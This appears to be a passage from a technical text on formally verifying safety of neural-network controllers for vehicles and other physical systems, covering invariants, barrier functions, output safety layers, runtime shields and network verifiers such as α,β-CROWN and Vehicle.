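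Better shapes help, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the error "may explode" and that these methods can usually verify safety only for a limited time. Daggitt adds in his 2026 talk that performance falls rapidly as the number of steps and the model's complexity grow.

Other researchers fit a candidate invariant to data and then prove that it holds. Tuncali and colleagues did this for a network that steers a car along a straight path at constant speed. They simulated drives from random starting states and fitted a quadratic function that decreases along all of them. They then used dReal, a solver that can handle the exponentials in smooth networks, to search for a state where the function doesn't decrease. If dReal found one, they simulated a drive from that state and fitted the function again. Once it found none, they looked for a threshold such that the ellipse where the function stays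 below it contains every starting state and no unsafe one. They could handle networks with a thousand neurons, but the procedure can end without an answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained two networks together, a controller and a barrier function. For a similar car, the controller had 5 neurons in its middle layer and the barrier function had 10. Training penalised violations of the three barrier conditions on a grid of 256 × 256 points. A solver then checked the states between the points.

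Both cars have only two state variables, the distance from the path and the angle to it. With 256 values for each of six variables, the training grid would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ points. Zhao and colleagues could sample more sparsely, but the solver would still have to cover the space between the samples. Tuncali and colleagues admit that they had not tried real designs and so had not met the problems of scale. These experiments make it plausible that a computer can find invariants for small plants without an expert, but they provide little evidence about large ones.

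More recent work still divides up the state space. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a function V that is zero at a chosen resting point, positive everywhere else, and meant to fall at every step. They cut a region around the resting point into cells and prove for each cell that V falls. They then find the smallest value of V in a ring just outside the region, wide enough that the system can't jump over it in one step. The states in the region with a lower V form an invariant, because V would have to rise for the system to enter the ring. Training V and the controller from random weights often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one. They test the method on two classic small problems, an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a path.

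A designer who uses types can reuse these results. An invariant found for one trained network is control invariant, so it can go into the type and stay there when the designer replaces the network. The barrier functions of Tuncali and Zhao need one correction, because their models assume the controller reacts continuously. A controller that decides ten times per second needs a larger safety margin. In the braking example, coasting increased the required distance from 40 metres to 42.

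### When constraints conflict

Most machines have to satisfy more than one safety condition. Even if each condition has an invariant in which every state has a permitted action, the combined invariant may contain states where no single action satisfies all the conditions.

Suppose the braking car must also brake no harder than 3 m/s², because another car is following closely. At a gap of 41 metres, it can satisfy both rules by braking at between about 2.5 and 3 m/s². At 40 metres, it must brake at 5 m/s² to avoid the obstacle, which breaks the second rule, so Safe(s) is empty. Intersecting the two types therefore gives a type that no total function can satisfy. The designer has to derive a new invariant with B = 3, which raises the stopping distance from 40 metres to about 67. If the following car can appear at any moment, the controller must always keep this larger distance, or the designer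 must rank the rules and accept that the guarantee no longer covers the lower-ranked one.

Sometimes no smaller invariant exists. Suppose a row of parked vehicles narrows the cross-wind car's road from 6 units to 4. The half-width is now 2, of which wind and sensor still take up 1.75, so the controller's share drops from 1.25 to 0.25. Its output must be within 0.25 of the centre of the permitted interval, which is difficult but possible. If the vehicles stick out by another half unit, the share is zero and the inequality permits no output. The car then needs a better sensor, less wind or a different road, because a better network would not help.

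In work on run-time enforcers for learned controllers, often called shields, a set of rules is realizable if some permitted action exists whatever the environment does. Checking realizability again means proving premise 3, this time for all the rules together. If the designer skips this check, the system can reach a state where the shield must reject every action, including the one it would substitute.

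### Safety without progress

A controller that always applies full braking has the braking car's safety type. So does one that never lets the car leave its parking space, because a car at rest needs no distance to stop. An invariant defines only which states the system must avoid, so it does not require the car to move.

The same thing can happen less visibly. In the cross-wind, a controller that always returns y − 2x + 1.2 is permitted at every step, but in steady wind and with a perfect sensor it keeps the car 1.2 units off centre for ever. For the 1990 car, a separate theorem, proved in Imandra, rules out such behaviour by showing that if the wind stays constant for at least four steps, the car returns to the centre line and remains there until the wind changes. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues also prove progress as a separate theorem in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation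 Neural Network Controllers*. Their ground vehicle has to arrive at a given place with a given heading and speed, and they prove that it can reach any feasible waypoint.

The designer usually leaves progress to training. For Daggitt and colleagues, a main challenge for the field is to make the safety-critical properties provable while the network optimises for everything else, such as reaching waypoints. Zhao and colleagues found that their learned controllers usually respected the safety limits but could perform poorly in other ways, for example by being unstable. They had to change the training to improve this.

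A type can require progress if the designer can express it as a condition on single steps. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do this with their function V for a system that should settle at a resting point, permitting an action only if it makes V smaller. They exclude a small area around the resting point, where V falls too little to check reliably. For a car driving to a destination, the condition could be that the remaining distance shrinks at every step. But when the car has to wait behind an obstacle, no safe action makes progress, so the type that combines both conditions is empty. A progress condition that a controller can always meet has to include an exception for such states, much as Imandra's theorem guarantees a return to the centre line only if the wind holds steady.

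## Forcing the network's output into the safe set

Once an invariant works and Safe(s) is a known set, the designer must write the fixed code that makes premise 1 true. The choice of method depends mostly on the shape of the safe set, and a careless choice can make the controller hard to train.

### Rescaling into an interval

The cross-wind car has the simplest kind of safe set, an interval. The earlier tanh formula left a margin of 0.05 at each end, but a formula can also use the whole interval:

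```
action = previous − 2·current + 1.25·tanh(r)
```

Here r is the network's raw output, and "previous" and "current" are the two sensor readings. The safety inequality limits action + 2·current − previous. Substituting the formula for the action leaves 1.25·tanh(r), which is strictly between −1.25 and 1.25 because tanh never reaches 1 or −1. The action therefore has the safe type for every r, even if the network is untrained.

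With a current reading of 1.25 and a previous reading of 0, the action is −2.5 when r = 0, about −1.55 when r = 1, and about −3.45 when r = −1. When r = 1,000, the action should be just below −1.25, but a computer rounds tanh(1,000) to exactly 1 and returns the forbidden endpoint. This rounding error is a good reason to keep the margin.

The formula doesn't exclude any permitted action. To produce a permitted action u, the network has to output

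```
r = artanh((u + 2·current − previous) / 1.25)
```

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A designer can treat any other interval, from lo to hi, in the same way with lo + (hi − lo)·(1 + tanh(r))/2. As Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, point out, the sigmoid, a standard network component with a similar S-shaped curve, already imposes upper and lower limits like this.

Rescaling each of a machine's controls separately works if their limits are independent, but often they aren't. For example, braking and steering share a car's limited tyre grip. Suppose that, in suitable units, the squares of the two must add up to at most 1. Each control can range from −1 to 1 on its own, but braking at 0.9 while steering at 0.8 gives a total of 1.45, and the car skids.

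Rescaling also fails silently if the interval is empty, because when lo is greater than hi the formula still returns a number between them, although no number is permitted. The proof that Safe(s) is never empty inside the invariant rules this out.

### Why clipping can stall training

The safety layer described earlier for the car clips the network's output to the interval instead of rescaling it. A designer can add clipping to a finished network because it doesn't change permitted actions, but can't add the tanh formula that late because it would change them. For example, if a finished network outputs the permitted value −2 for the readings above, clipping sends −2 to the steering, but the tanh formula treats −2 as r and sends about −3.7.

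Clipping can prevent the network from learning from some readings. Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the error. Suppose the best action for these readings is −2.5, but the network outputs 0. The safety layer clips this to −1.3, which is 1.2 too high. If the network's output falls slightly to −0.1, the layer still sends −1.3 and the error stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and these readings contribute nothing to the weight updates. Training on other readings may move the output back into the interval, because the network uses the same weights for all readings, but this isn't guaranteed.

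With tanh, any change in r changes the action, at a rate of 1.25·(1 − tanh²(r)). This rate is 1.25 at r = 0, about 0.012 at r = 3 and about 0.00000001 at r = 10, so training can stall here too if the raw outputs grow large. Designers usually start training with small weights, though, so r begins near zero, where the rate is highest and the action is close to the centre of the interval. Designers who prefer clipping can add a training penalty based on how far the raw output falls outside the interval, which restores a gradient there.

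### Masking a list of actions

Some controllers choose from a finite list of actions. The network gives each action a score, and a mask removes the actions that are not in Safe(s). Softmax then turns the remaining scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose the controller of the braking car from the previous section chooses one of four accelerations every 0.1 seconds. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 41 metres from the obstacle. The second column of the table comes from the braking condition, and the scores are made up.

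| Acceleration (m/s²) | Gap required (m) | Score | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 40.00 | 0 | 3% | 27% |
| −2.5 | 40.99 | 1 | 9% | 73% |
| 0 | 42.00 | 3 | 64% | 0% |
| 2 | 42.81 | 2 | 24% | 0% |

Without the mask, this network would probably have coasted into a state where a crash was unavoidable. The mask leaves only the two braking actions available. Training works normally, since the probabilities of those actions still depend on their scores.

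The invariant has to fit the list of actions. If the hardest braking on the list were 2.5 m/s², the car would need 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40, and the designer would have to prove a new invariant. If the car does leave the invariant, the mask removes every action and softmax divides zero by zero. Programmers often avoid this error by giving masked actions a huge negative score instead of removing them. But when all four actions are masked, they have the same score, so the controller picks one at random and nobody notices the problem.

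Masking also requires checking every action on the list. A drone with four rotors and 100 power levels per rotor has 100 million combinations to check at every step.

### Projecting onto the nearest safe action

For linked controls such as braking and steering, the layer can solve a small optimisation problem. Given the network's proposal n, it finds the member of Safe(s) closest to n, which mathematicians call the projection of n onto the set:

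```
action = the z in Safe(s) that minimises |z − n|²
```

In the tyre example, projecting (0.9, 0.8) gives about (0.75, 0.66), which reduces both controls in proportion. For a single control with an interval of safe values, projection is the same as clipping.

If the only limit is one linear inequality, k·u ≤ b, where k and u are lists of numbers and k·u is the sum of their products, the answer is a simple formula:

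```
action = n − k · max(0, k·n − b) / |k|²
```

The max is the amount by which n breaks the inequality, or zero if n satisfies it. In an example from Min and Azizan, the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second, so the formula changes (3, 5) to (4, 4). The gradient is now zero in only one direction, and training can still improve the action along the boundary. If the network's output moves from (3, 5) to (2, 6), the result is still (4, 4), but if it moves to (4, 6), the result becomes (5, 5).

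With several inequalities, correcting one can break another. HardNet, the output layer that Min and Azizan propose, avoids this by correcting the output without changing the values of the inequalities it already satisfies. Suppose the limits are u₁ ≤ 1 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, and the network outputs (2, −3), which breaks only the first. The nearest safe action is (1, −3), but HardNet returns (1, −2) because this keeps the sum at −1. This action is farther from the network's output than necessary, but the layer can compute it with a single formula.

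The formula works only if a safe action exists and the inequalities are independent, so there can't be more inequalities than controls (an upper and a lower limit on the same quantity count as one). For a vehicle with two controls, such as steering and acceleration, it can therefore handle the conditions for two obstacles but not three. Under these assumptions, Min and Azizan prove that if ordinary networks can approximate every function in some broad class, networks with the layer can approximate every function in that class that satisfies the inequalities. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a good approximation.

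*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles larger sets of constraints, including curved ones such as the tyre limit. Its layer splits the constraints into two groups, chosen so that projecting onto each group alone is easy. It then alternates between the two projections, correcting each time for the previous step, and the result converges to the true projection.

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet, a network with a layer that forces its output to satisfy the constraints, on optimisation problems with 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. On a desktop graphics card, Πnet took about 6 milliseconds per problem, compared with 10 seconds for a conventional solver. A rival method, DC3, which repairs the network's output with a few correction steps, took under 2 milliseconds but broke the constraints by amounts that Grontas and colleagues call unacceptable for any meaningful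 application. Πnet's speed advantage over a conventional solver disappears for a car with two or three controls. On small problems of a related type, a conventional solver took 0.05 milliseconds and Πnet took 9 milliseconds.

### Adding the constraint during or after training

Grontas and colleagues advise against training the network without constraints and adding the projection layer afterwards, even though projection leaves safe outputs unchanged. Suppose the best output for an input x is x + 2, but the output must be at most x, and the best output within that limit is x − 2. A network trained without the constraint learns to output x + 2. The projection then returns x, the nearest permitted value, which is worse than x − 2. A network trained with the layer in place could learn to output x − 2.

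The network may learn x − 2 when trained with the projection layer, but this isn't guaranteed. With a single output, projection is the same as clipping, so if the network's output starts above x, the gradient is zero and the output may stay there.

Instead of adding a layer, designers often use a penalty, which counts constraint violations as part of the training error. Grontas and colleagues compared the two on a small control task in which a point had to stay inside a square while moving towards a target outside it. With a large penalty, the network kept the point inside the square but planned worse routes, and with a small one it broke the constraint. Their layer kept the point inside the square, to within 0.001, in all 1,000 tests, and the objective value was on average 0.02% above the optimum.

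### Filtering with a barrier function

The control barrier function in the previous section gives a different linear limit on the action in each state. For the braking car, with h as the stopping distance minus the gap, the condition dh/dt ≤ −αh becomes an upper limit on the acceleration a:

```
a ≤ B · (α·(gap − v²/(2B))/v − 1)
```

If the network proposes an acceleration above this limit, the filter replaces it with the limit. At 20 m/s with B = 5 and α = 1, the limit is 5 m/s² at a gap of 80 metres, 0 at 60 metres and −5 m/s² at 40 metres, where the car has to brake fully.

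A larger α delays the braking, but α can't be arbitrarily large because the condition assumes that the controller reacts continuously. If α is 20 and the gap is 41 metres, the limit is zero, so the car may coast. A controller that decides every 0.1 seconds then lets the car roll 2 metres to a gap of 39 metres, one metre less than it needs to stop.

The formula also divides by v, so it needs a separate case for a stationary car. When the car stops at the boundary, the limit contains zero divided by zero, which evaluates to "not a number". HardNet requires independent inequalities, and they are not independent in this state because acceleration has no immediate effect on h when the car is at rest.

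Min and Azizan tested barrier constraints on a simulated vehicle that had to drive to a target past two elliptical obstacles. They started with a hand-designed controller that ignores obstacles and trained networks to correct its actions. The cost in the table adds up distance from the target and control effort along the route, so lower is better.

| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time on the test set (ms) | Training time (min) |
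|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed controller with barrier filter | 948 | 0 | 579 | none |
| Network without constraints | 422 | 157.6 | 0.23 | 256 |
| Network with penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 | 255 |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 | 638 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 | 370 |

HardNet's cost was 23% higher than the unconstrained network's, and training took 44% longer. Some of the extra cost is unavoidable, because the lowest-cost route may go straight through an obstacle. The table reports violations of the barrier condition, which limits how fast the vehicle may approach an obstacle, so a violation isn't necessarily a collision. In the route that Min and Azizan plot, the network with the penalty breaks the condition but appears to miss both obstacles.

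HardNet's cost was also 45% lower than that of the filtered hand-designed controller. This shows that training helps, but it doesn't show whether the layer has to be present during training, because the hand-designed controller was never trained. Testing that would require adding a filter to the unconstrained network after training and measuring the resulting cost.

### Monitors and ModelPlex

A monitor only tests whether the proposed action is safe. It doesn't have to find the nearest safe action, so the safe set can have any shape, though the designer still has to find the right test.

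ModelPlex derives the test from a proof. It is part of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a program with continuous motion. The designer first writes a model in which the controller may choose any action that passes a condition. For the braking car, leaving aside the case where it stops in the middle of a step, the model would be roughly

```
repeat:
    choose any acceleration a
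    continue only if  a ≥ −B
        and  gap ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B)
    let the car drive for at most T seconds
```

The designer then proves in KeYmaera X that the car never hits the obstacle, however often this program repeats. Since the model allows any choice that passes the condition, the proof covers every controller whose choices all pass it, including a neural network. ModelPlex turns the model into a formula that is true only if the model allows the proposed action in the measured state. The formula consists of inequalities joined by "and" and "or", so evaluating it takes almost no time. The designer could write such a test by hand, but ModelPlex also proves that its formula matches the model.

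Kopylov and colleagues applied this method to a US Army off-road vehicle with a small neural network controller. Their proof that the vehicle can reach any feasible waypoint relies on a theorem that every safe state has a permitted steering angle until the vehicle arrives. The theorem guarantees that this angle stays safe for some time, but that time depends on the state and may be very short. This is enough in their model because the controller can change the steering at any moment. For a controller that decides at fixed intervals, the theorem doesn't rule out states in which no angle stays safe until the next decision.

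In a simple simulator, the network alone reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints, and the monitor worked as intended. Kopylov and colleagues could not use the monitor on the real vehicle because the proof assumes that steering responds instantly, and the vehicle's does not. They also had to loosen their first definition of a safe state because it rejected too many of the route planner's waypoints. The trained networks still tended to drive more aggressively than the looser definition allows. Kopylov and colleagues suspect that this definition is also stricter than necessary, in which case the monitor would be safe but would interrupt the network needlessly.

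A team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used ModelPlex for aircraft. In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) describe a fallback controller that takes over when only a particular action can prevent a collision. They were concerned that the two controllers could interfere with each other. For example, the main controller might turn the aircraft left towards its destination, the fallback might turn it right to avoid another aircraft, and the main controller might turn it left again once the danger had passed, restarting the cycle. The aircraft might never arrive, even though every action was safe. This concern led the team to look for ways to prove a network safe without a fallback.

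### An earlier shield made from a program

A fallback controller can be generated automatically from the network it is meant to protect, as Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) showed in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. Their networks came from reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect a reward.

One of their examples is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The method looks for a very simple program that imitates the network, such as

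```
action = −12.05·angle − 5.87·(angular velocity)
```

The method adjusts the two numbers at random and keeps changes that make the program act more like the network without letting the pendulum fall in simulation. A solver then searches for a barrier function that proves the program safe. If it finds none, the method tries again with a smaller set of starting states, and adds programs until they cover all starting states. For a stricter version of the pendulum, the method needed three programs.

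While the system runs, the shield predicts the next state from the network's proposed action. If that state is inside the invariant proved for the program, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the program chooses the action for that step. The prediction is slightly wrong because it assumes that speeds stay constant during the step. For a car accelerating at 2 m/s² with steps of 0.01 seconds, it overestimates the remaining gap by 0.1 millimetres per step. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the error can be larger for systems that respond less regularly, and recommend more precise formulas for them.

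They tested 15 systems, each in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps. In seven, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. In the other eight, each unprotected network failed between 8 and 371 times, and the shields prevented every failure. Shields intervened rarely and usually increased the running time by less than 10%. In the worst case, an oscillator with 18 variables, the shield intervened in about 2% of steps and added 21% to the running time. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary.

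The interventions often came in bursts. In a simulated line of eight cars, the network failed 40 times without the shield, but the shield intervened 1,080 times. This was because the network often output another unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield had to keep correcting it until the cars reached a state that the network could handle.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how many steps each system took to settle into a steady state. The self-driving car took 146 steps with the shielded network and 514 with the simple program alone, which justifies keeping the network. They did not report the figure for the network without a shield, so the experiments don't show how much the shield itself reduces performance.

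With a new obstacle on the car's course, the old network failed 203 times. Generating a new shield took six and a half minutes, compared with at least 25 minutes to train a network of that size. The new shield prevented the failures but intervened 108,320 times, so its program was controlling the car part of the time.

A designer who uses a monitor during training has to decide which action the network should learn from. If the network proposes accelerating, the fallback brakes and all goes well, a badly designed training procedure credits the good result to accelerating. The network then learns to keep proposing an action that the monitor will always reject. The procedure should record the action that the machine actually took, or subtract reward for each intervention. Kopylov and colleagues expect such a penalty to produce a network that doesn't trigger the monitor. They left it out because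 they wanted to see which actions the network would treat as safe by itself.

### Solvers that return slightly unsafe actions

A layer that approaches the projection step by step may stop at an answer just outside the safe set. Πnet satisfies equality constraints at every step, up to rounding error, but can slightly violate inequality constraints. Grontas and colleagues accept an answer if it violates no constraint by more than 0.001. They prove that the answer converges to the true projection, but they choose the number of steps by testing on 150 sample problems, so the accuracy they report is measured rather than proven. Min and Azizan object to such methods because no fixed number of steps guarantees that the constraints hold.

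How much this matters depends on the plant. For the cross-wind car, an error of 0.001 raises the limit in the safety inequality from 1.25 to 1.251. By the proof in the previous section, the car then stays within 3.001 units of the centre line instead of 3. The error doesn't accumulate, because the proof bounds each new position without using the previous action.

The braking car tolerates less solver error. At 20 m/s and a gap of exactly 40 metres, it must brake at 5 m/s². If the solver returns 4.999, the gap after one step is 0.4 millimetres too short. The resulting collision would be harmless, but the car has left the invariant, so no permitted action exists. The solver's problem at the next step therefore has no solution, and it could return any value.

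A designer can avoid this by giving the solver a smaller safe set, just as the car's clipping layer uses 1.2 instead of 1.25. This works if the margin is larger than the solver's greatest possible error, which again requires a proof. A simpler option is to add a monitor that tests the solver's answer. If the answer passes, the machine uses it, and if not, the fallback takes over. The typechecker then has to check only the test and the fallback, however complicated the solver is.

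### Safe sets with a hole in the middle

Projection works best on convex sets, meaning sets that contain the whole straight line between any two of their members. Intervals and discs are convex. But suppose a car is heading straight for a pillar and can avoid it by steering at least 1 unit to the left or at least 1 unit to the right. The safe set then has two separate parts:

```
Safe(s) = { u : u ≤ −1 or u ≥ 1 }
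```

When the safe set has a hole, the average of two safe actions can cause a collision. If half the drivers in a training set swerve left around a pillar and half swerve right, a network that learns the average drives straight into it. Projection makes the action safe, but the result jumps between the two sides of the hole. If the hole runs from −1 to 1, an output of 0.01 becomes 1, whereas −0.01 becomes −1. Training can't move the action gradually from one side to the other, because the projection's gradient is zero throughout the hole.

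Πnet requires convex sets. Grontas and colleagues used it to plan routes for several vehicles at once, and the plans respected every vehicle's limits on position, speed and acceleration. They left out the requirement that vehicles stay clear of each other, because the set of positions that satisfies it isn't convex. For future work, they suggest replacing such a set with a series of convex approximations.

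Barrier functions avoid part of the problem because, although the positions outside an obstacle don't form a convex set, the barrier condition in each state is a single linear inequality on the action, which HardNet can enforce. But the filter may exclude good actions. If the vehicle is heading straight for the centre of an obstacle, steering either way makes no immediate difference to the distance, so the nearest safe action may be to brake, in which case the vehicle stops in front of the obstacle and stays there.

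The designer can also split the decision in two. One part of the network chooses left or right, with a mask that removes a blocked side, and another part chooses how sharply to steer, with a rescaling formula for the chosen side. Gavranović uses the same construction for a type with two alternatives. But the number of alternatives doubles with each pillar the car can pass on either side, so ten pillars give 1,024 combinations.

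## Proving an unconstrained network safe after training

Without a safety layer or a monitor, the designer has to prove that every output of the trained network is permitted. Prebet and colleagues give good reasons for doing this. Some machines have no obvious fallback controller, and a network proved safe can run without a monitor. A failed proof can also reveal unsafe behaviour that never shows up in a simulator.

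### Bounding a two-neuron network

Consider a simplified car with a single sensor reading x, between −1 and 1. An output u is safe if u + x lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The network has two neurons:

```
h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(−x)
u  = h₂ − h₁
```

If x is 0.6, the neurons return 0.6 and 0, so u is −0.6. If x is −0.6, they return 0 and 0.6, so u is 0.6. The network always outputs −x, so u + x is always zero and the controller is safe. A person can spot this pattern with two neurons but not with two hundred, so a verifier needs a method that doesn't depend on spotting it.

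The crudest method passes ranges through the network. Since x is between −1 and 1, each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, u is between −1 and 1, and u + x is between −2 and 2. This range is far too wide because the method does not track how u depends on x. It allows u = 1 and x = 1 together, although the network outputs 1 only when x is −1.

Bound propagation keeps track of this dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how this works in α,β-CROWN, a verifier that they describe as state of the art. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number ℓ to a positive number m, then

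```
α·z  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  m·(z − ℓ)/(m − ℓ)        for any α from 0 to 1
```

For the two neurons, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. With α = 0, the lower line is zero, and the upper bound on u + x becomes

```
u + x  =  h₂ − h₁ + x  ≤  (1 − x)/2 − 0 + x  =  (1 + x)/2  ≤  1
```

By symmetry, the lower bound is −1, so the range is half as wide as before. The verifier can also adjust the slope α. With α = 1/2, the upper bound is (1 − x)/2 − x/2 + x = 0.5 for every x, and the lower bound is −0.5.

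The limit is 0.4, so the verifier still can't confirm that this controller is safe, even though it is. The remaining error arises because a straight line can't follow the corner in ReLU's graph. At x = 0 both neurons return zero, but the upper lines allow each to return 0.5.

The verifier therefore splits the range of x in half. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron's input is never positive, so it returns 0, and the first neuron returns x. Neither neuron has a corner inside this range, so the bounds are exact and u + x = 0. The other half works the same way, and the two cases together prove the property.

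Bigger networks need more splits because their neurons have corners in different places. The number of cases can double with every neuron, but the verifier usually needs far fewer because it stops splitting a region as soon as the bounds there are good enough. α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics card. Before splitting, it searches for a counterexample by following the gradient towards a violation, then bounds the whole range in a single pass.

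### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property is true. A single pass of bound propagation is sound but incomplete, since it would return "unknown" for the two-neuron car. Splitting can make the method complete, at least for ReLU networks and linear conditions, because there are finitely many cases and the bounds in each are exact. In practice every verifier has a time limit and returns "unknown" when the time runs out. That result is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

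Two annual competitions compare verifiers on shared problems. VNN-COMP uses networks on their own, and ARCH-COMP has a category for networks in a control loop. The size of network a verifier can handle depends heavily on the property being proved. Daggitt and colleagues write that specialised verifiers have proved properties of networks with up to millions of neurons, whereas proofs done entirely inside an interactive theorem prover have handled only a few hundred.

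Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that verifiers which scale to hundreds of thousands of ReLU neurons check local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input don't change the answer. Most neurons stay on one side of their corner in such a small region. For the two-neuron car, a single pass is already exact if x is known to be between 0.5 and 0.6. That scale may not carry over to controllers, because a safety type requires a permitted action in every state of the invariant. For properties that cover a network's whole input space, Teuber and colleagues knew of contemporary work with 100 ReLU neurons, and their own largest network had 270.

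### From one decision to a whole trip

Open-loop verification proves properties of a network's inputs and outputs alone, so it needs a separate argument about the plant. Closed-loop verification includes the plant, usually by computing the reachable states step by step. Errors accumulate over these steps, as they did in the boxes around the cross-wind car, and Teuber and colleagues note that the resulting guarantees often cover seconds rather than minutes or hours. Such guarantees are a poor fit for cruise control, which has to be safe on a trip of any length.

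With an invariant, checking a single step is enough for a guarantee without a time limit. If N is the network and next(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a, the designer can ask the verifier either of two questions:

```
s in Inv   ⇒   N(s) is in Safe(s)
s in Inv   ⇒   next(s, N(s)) is in Inv
```

The first is open-loop and relies on a separate proof that permitted actions keep the state inside Inv (premise 2). The second includes the plant's equations, so it covers premises 1 and 2 together. Li and colleagues use the second form for many control problems, because α,β-CROWN accepts any function built from common operations, whether it is a network or an equation of motion.

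Verifiers like this one only accept boxes of input states, and few invariants are boxes. The braking car's invariant has a curved edge, gap ≥ v²/(2B). A box around it also contains states from which a crash is unavoidable, so no controller could take a safe step from every state in the box. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier check that each state in the box either is outside the invariant or has a safe next step. A car doing 20 m/s with 30 metres left passes automatically because it is outside the invariant, and the verifier only has to prove that there is a safe next step from states where the car can still avoid a crash.

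### Vehicle and the embedding gap

Networks learn best from inputs of similar size, so Daggitt and colleagues convert the cross-wind car's position readings from metres to numbers between 0 and 1 before passing them to the network. They add 4 to each reading, which lies between −4 and 4, and divide by 8. A reading of 1.25 becomes 0.65625.

This small conversion adds a step to the proof. Write ψ for the safety inequality in metres, ξ for the corresponding condition on converted numbers, and encode and decode for the code before and after the network. The proof then needs three lemmas:

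```
for every controller f:   ψ(f)  ⇒  the car stays on the road
for every network g:      ξ(g)  ⇒  ψ(decode ∘ g ∘ encode)
for this network N:       ξ(N)
```

The symbol ∘ composes functions, applying the one on the right first. An interactive theorem prover is well suited to the first lemma, which is about the car and the wind, and a network verifier is well suited to the third, but neither is well suited to the second. Network verifiers can't reason about arbitrary conversion code, and for a network that processes images, ξ may involve tens of thousands of inputs, too many to write out by hand in a theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the embedding gap.

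Designers usually deal with the gap by writing the condition separately for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and trusting that the versions agree. They can easily end up with versions that don't. If somebody retrained the car's network with readings converted from the range −5 to 5 but left the verifier's file unchanged, the verifier would check that u + 1.6x − 0.8y lies within 1.25 of zero. That check might well succeed, but the proof on paper needs the same bound on u + 2x − y.

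Vehicle generates all the versions from a single specification in metres. For the car it produces two queries for Marabou. In both, x₀ is the converted current reading, x₁ is the converted previous one, and each must lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, which corresponds to 3.25 metres either side of the centre line. Marabou looks for inputs for which the network's output u satisfies one of these:

```
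Query 1:   16·x₀ − 8·x₁ + u ≤ 2.75
Query 2:   16·x₀ − 8·x₁ + u ≥ 5.25
```

A solution to the first query is a pair of readings for which the network's output is too low, and a solution to the second is a pair for which the output is too high. For readings of 1.25 and 0, x₀ is 0.65625 and x₁ is 0.5, so the left-hand side is 6.5 + u. An output of −2.5 gives 4, which is between the two limits. An output of 0 gives 6.5, which is above the upper limit, so these readings would be a solution to the second query. Vehicle would then convert the solution back into metres for the designer. If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies the safety inequality everywhere.

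The result has to get back into Agda, which contains the proof about the car. Agda can't handle the network itself, so Vehicle exports it as a postulate, a function that Agda assumes to exist without seeing its definition. The statement that this function satisfies the inequality has no ordinary proof either. Instead, whenever Agda checks the file, a macro calls Vehicle, which looks up Marabou's earlier answer. Vehicle also compares the network file's hash, a fingerprint of its contents, with the one stored when Marabou ran. Rerunning Marabou each time would be impractical because Agda may recheck a file several times a minute while somebody is working on it.

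The Agda proof thus depends on both Marabou and Vehicle being correct. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that Vehicle translates specifications correctly for Marabou, but not that it exports them correctly to Agda. They are exploring certificates that Agda could check itself. Until those exist, Agda's safe mode, which forbids postulates, would reject the car's proof.

### Curved conditions: VerSAILLE and Mosaic

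Marabou handles only linear conditions, which is enough for the cross-wind car. But the braking condition contains the square of a speed, and Vehicle reports an error for such a specification. Teuber and colleagues built two methods for conditions like this. VerSAILLE works out what to prove about the network, and Mosaic proves it.

VerSAILLE starts from the kind of model that ModelPlex uses, a control envelope that somebody has already proved safe in KeYmaera X. Instead of evaluating ModelPlex's monitor formula while the car is driving, VerSAILLE requires a proof that the network satisfies this formula in every state of the invariant. For the braking car, with a as the network's output for the current gap and speed, the statement to prove is

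```
gap ≥ v²/(2B)   ⇒   a ≥ −B  and  gap ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B)
```

The verifier searches for a counterexample, a state where the left side is true and the right side is false. The state at 20 m/s and 41 metres is a counterexample if the network brakes at 2 m/s² there, but not if it brakes at 3 m/s².

If no counterexample exists, the network-controlled car is safe for unlimited time, because the envelope's proof covers every controller whose actions all pass the monitor's test. Teuber and colleagues make this argument precise by describing the network as a program in KeYmaera X's logic and proving that the envelope allows everything the program does. The guarantee covers the moving car even though the verifier's result is open-loop.

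Mosaic then divides the input space into regions and replaces each curve with straight lines above and below it, so that an ordinary linear verifier can do most of the verification. Between 18 and 20 m/s, for instance, the stopping-distance curve v²/10 lies just below the straight line joining its endpoints. At 19 m/s the curve gives 36.1 metres and the line gives 36.2.

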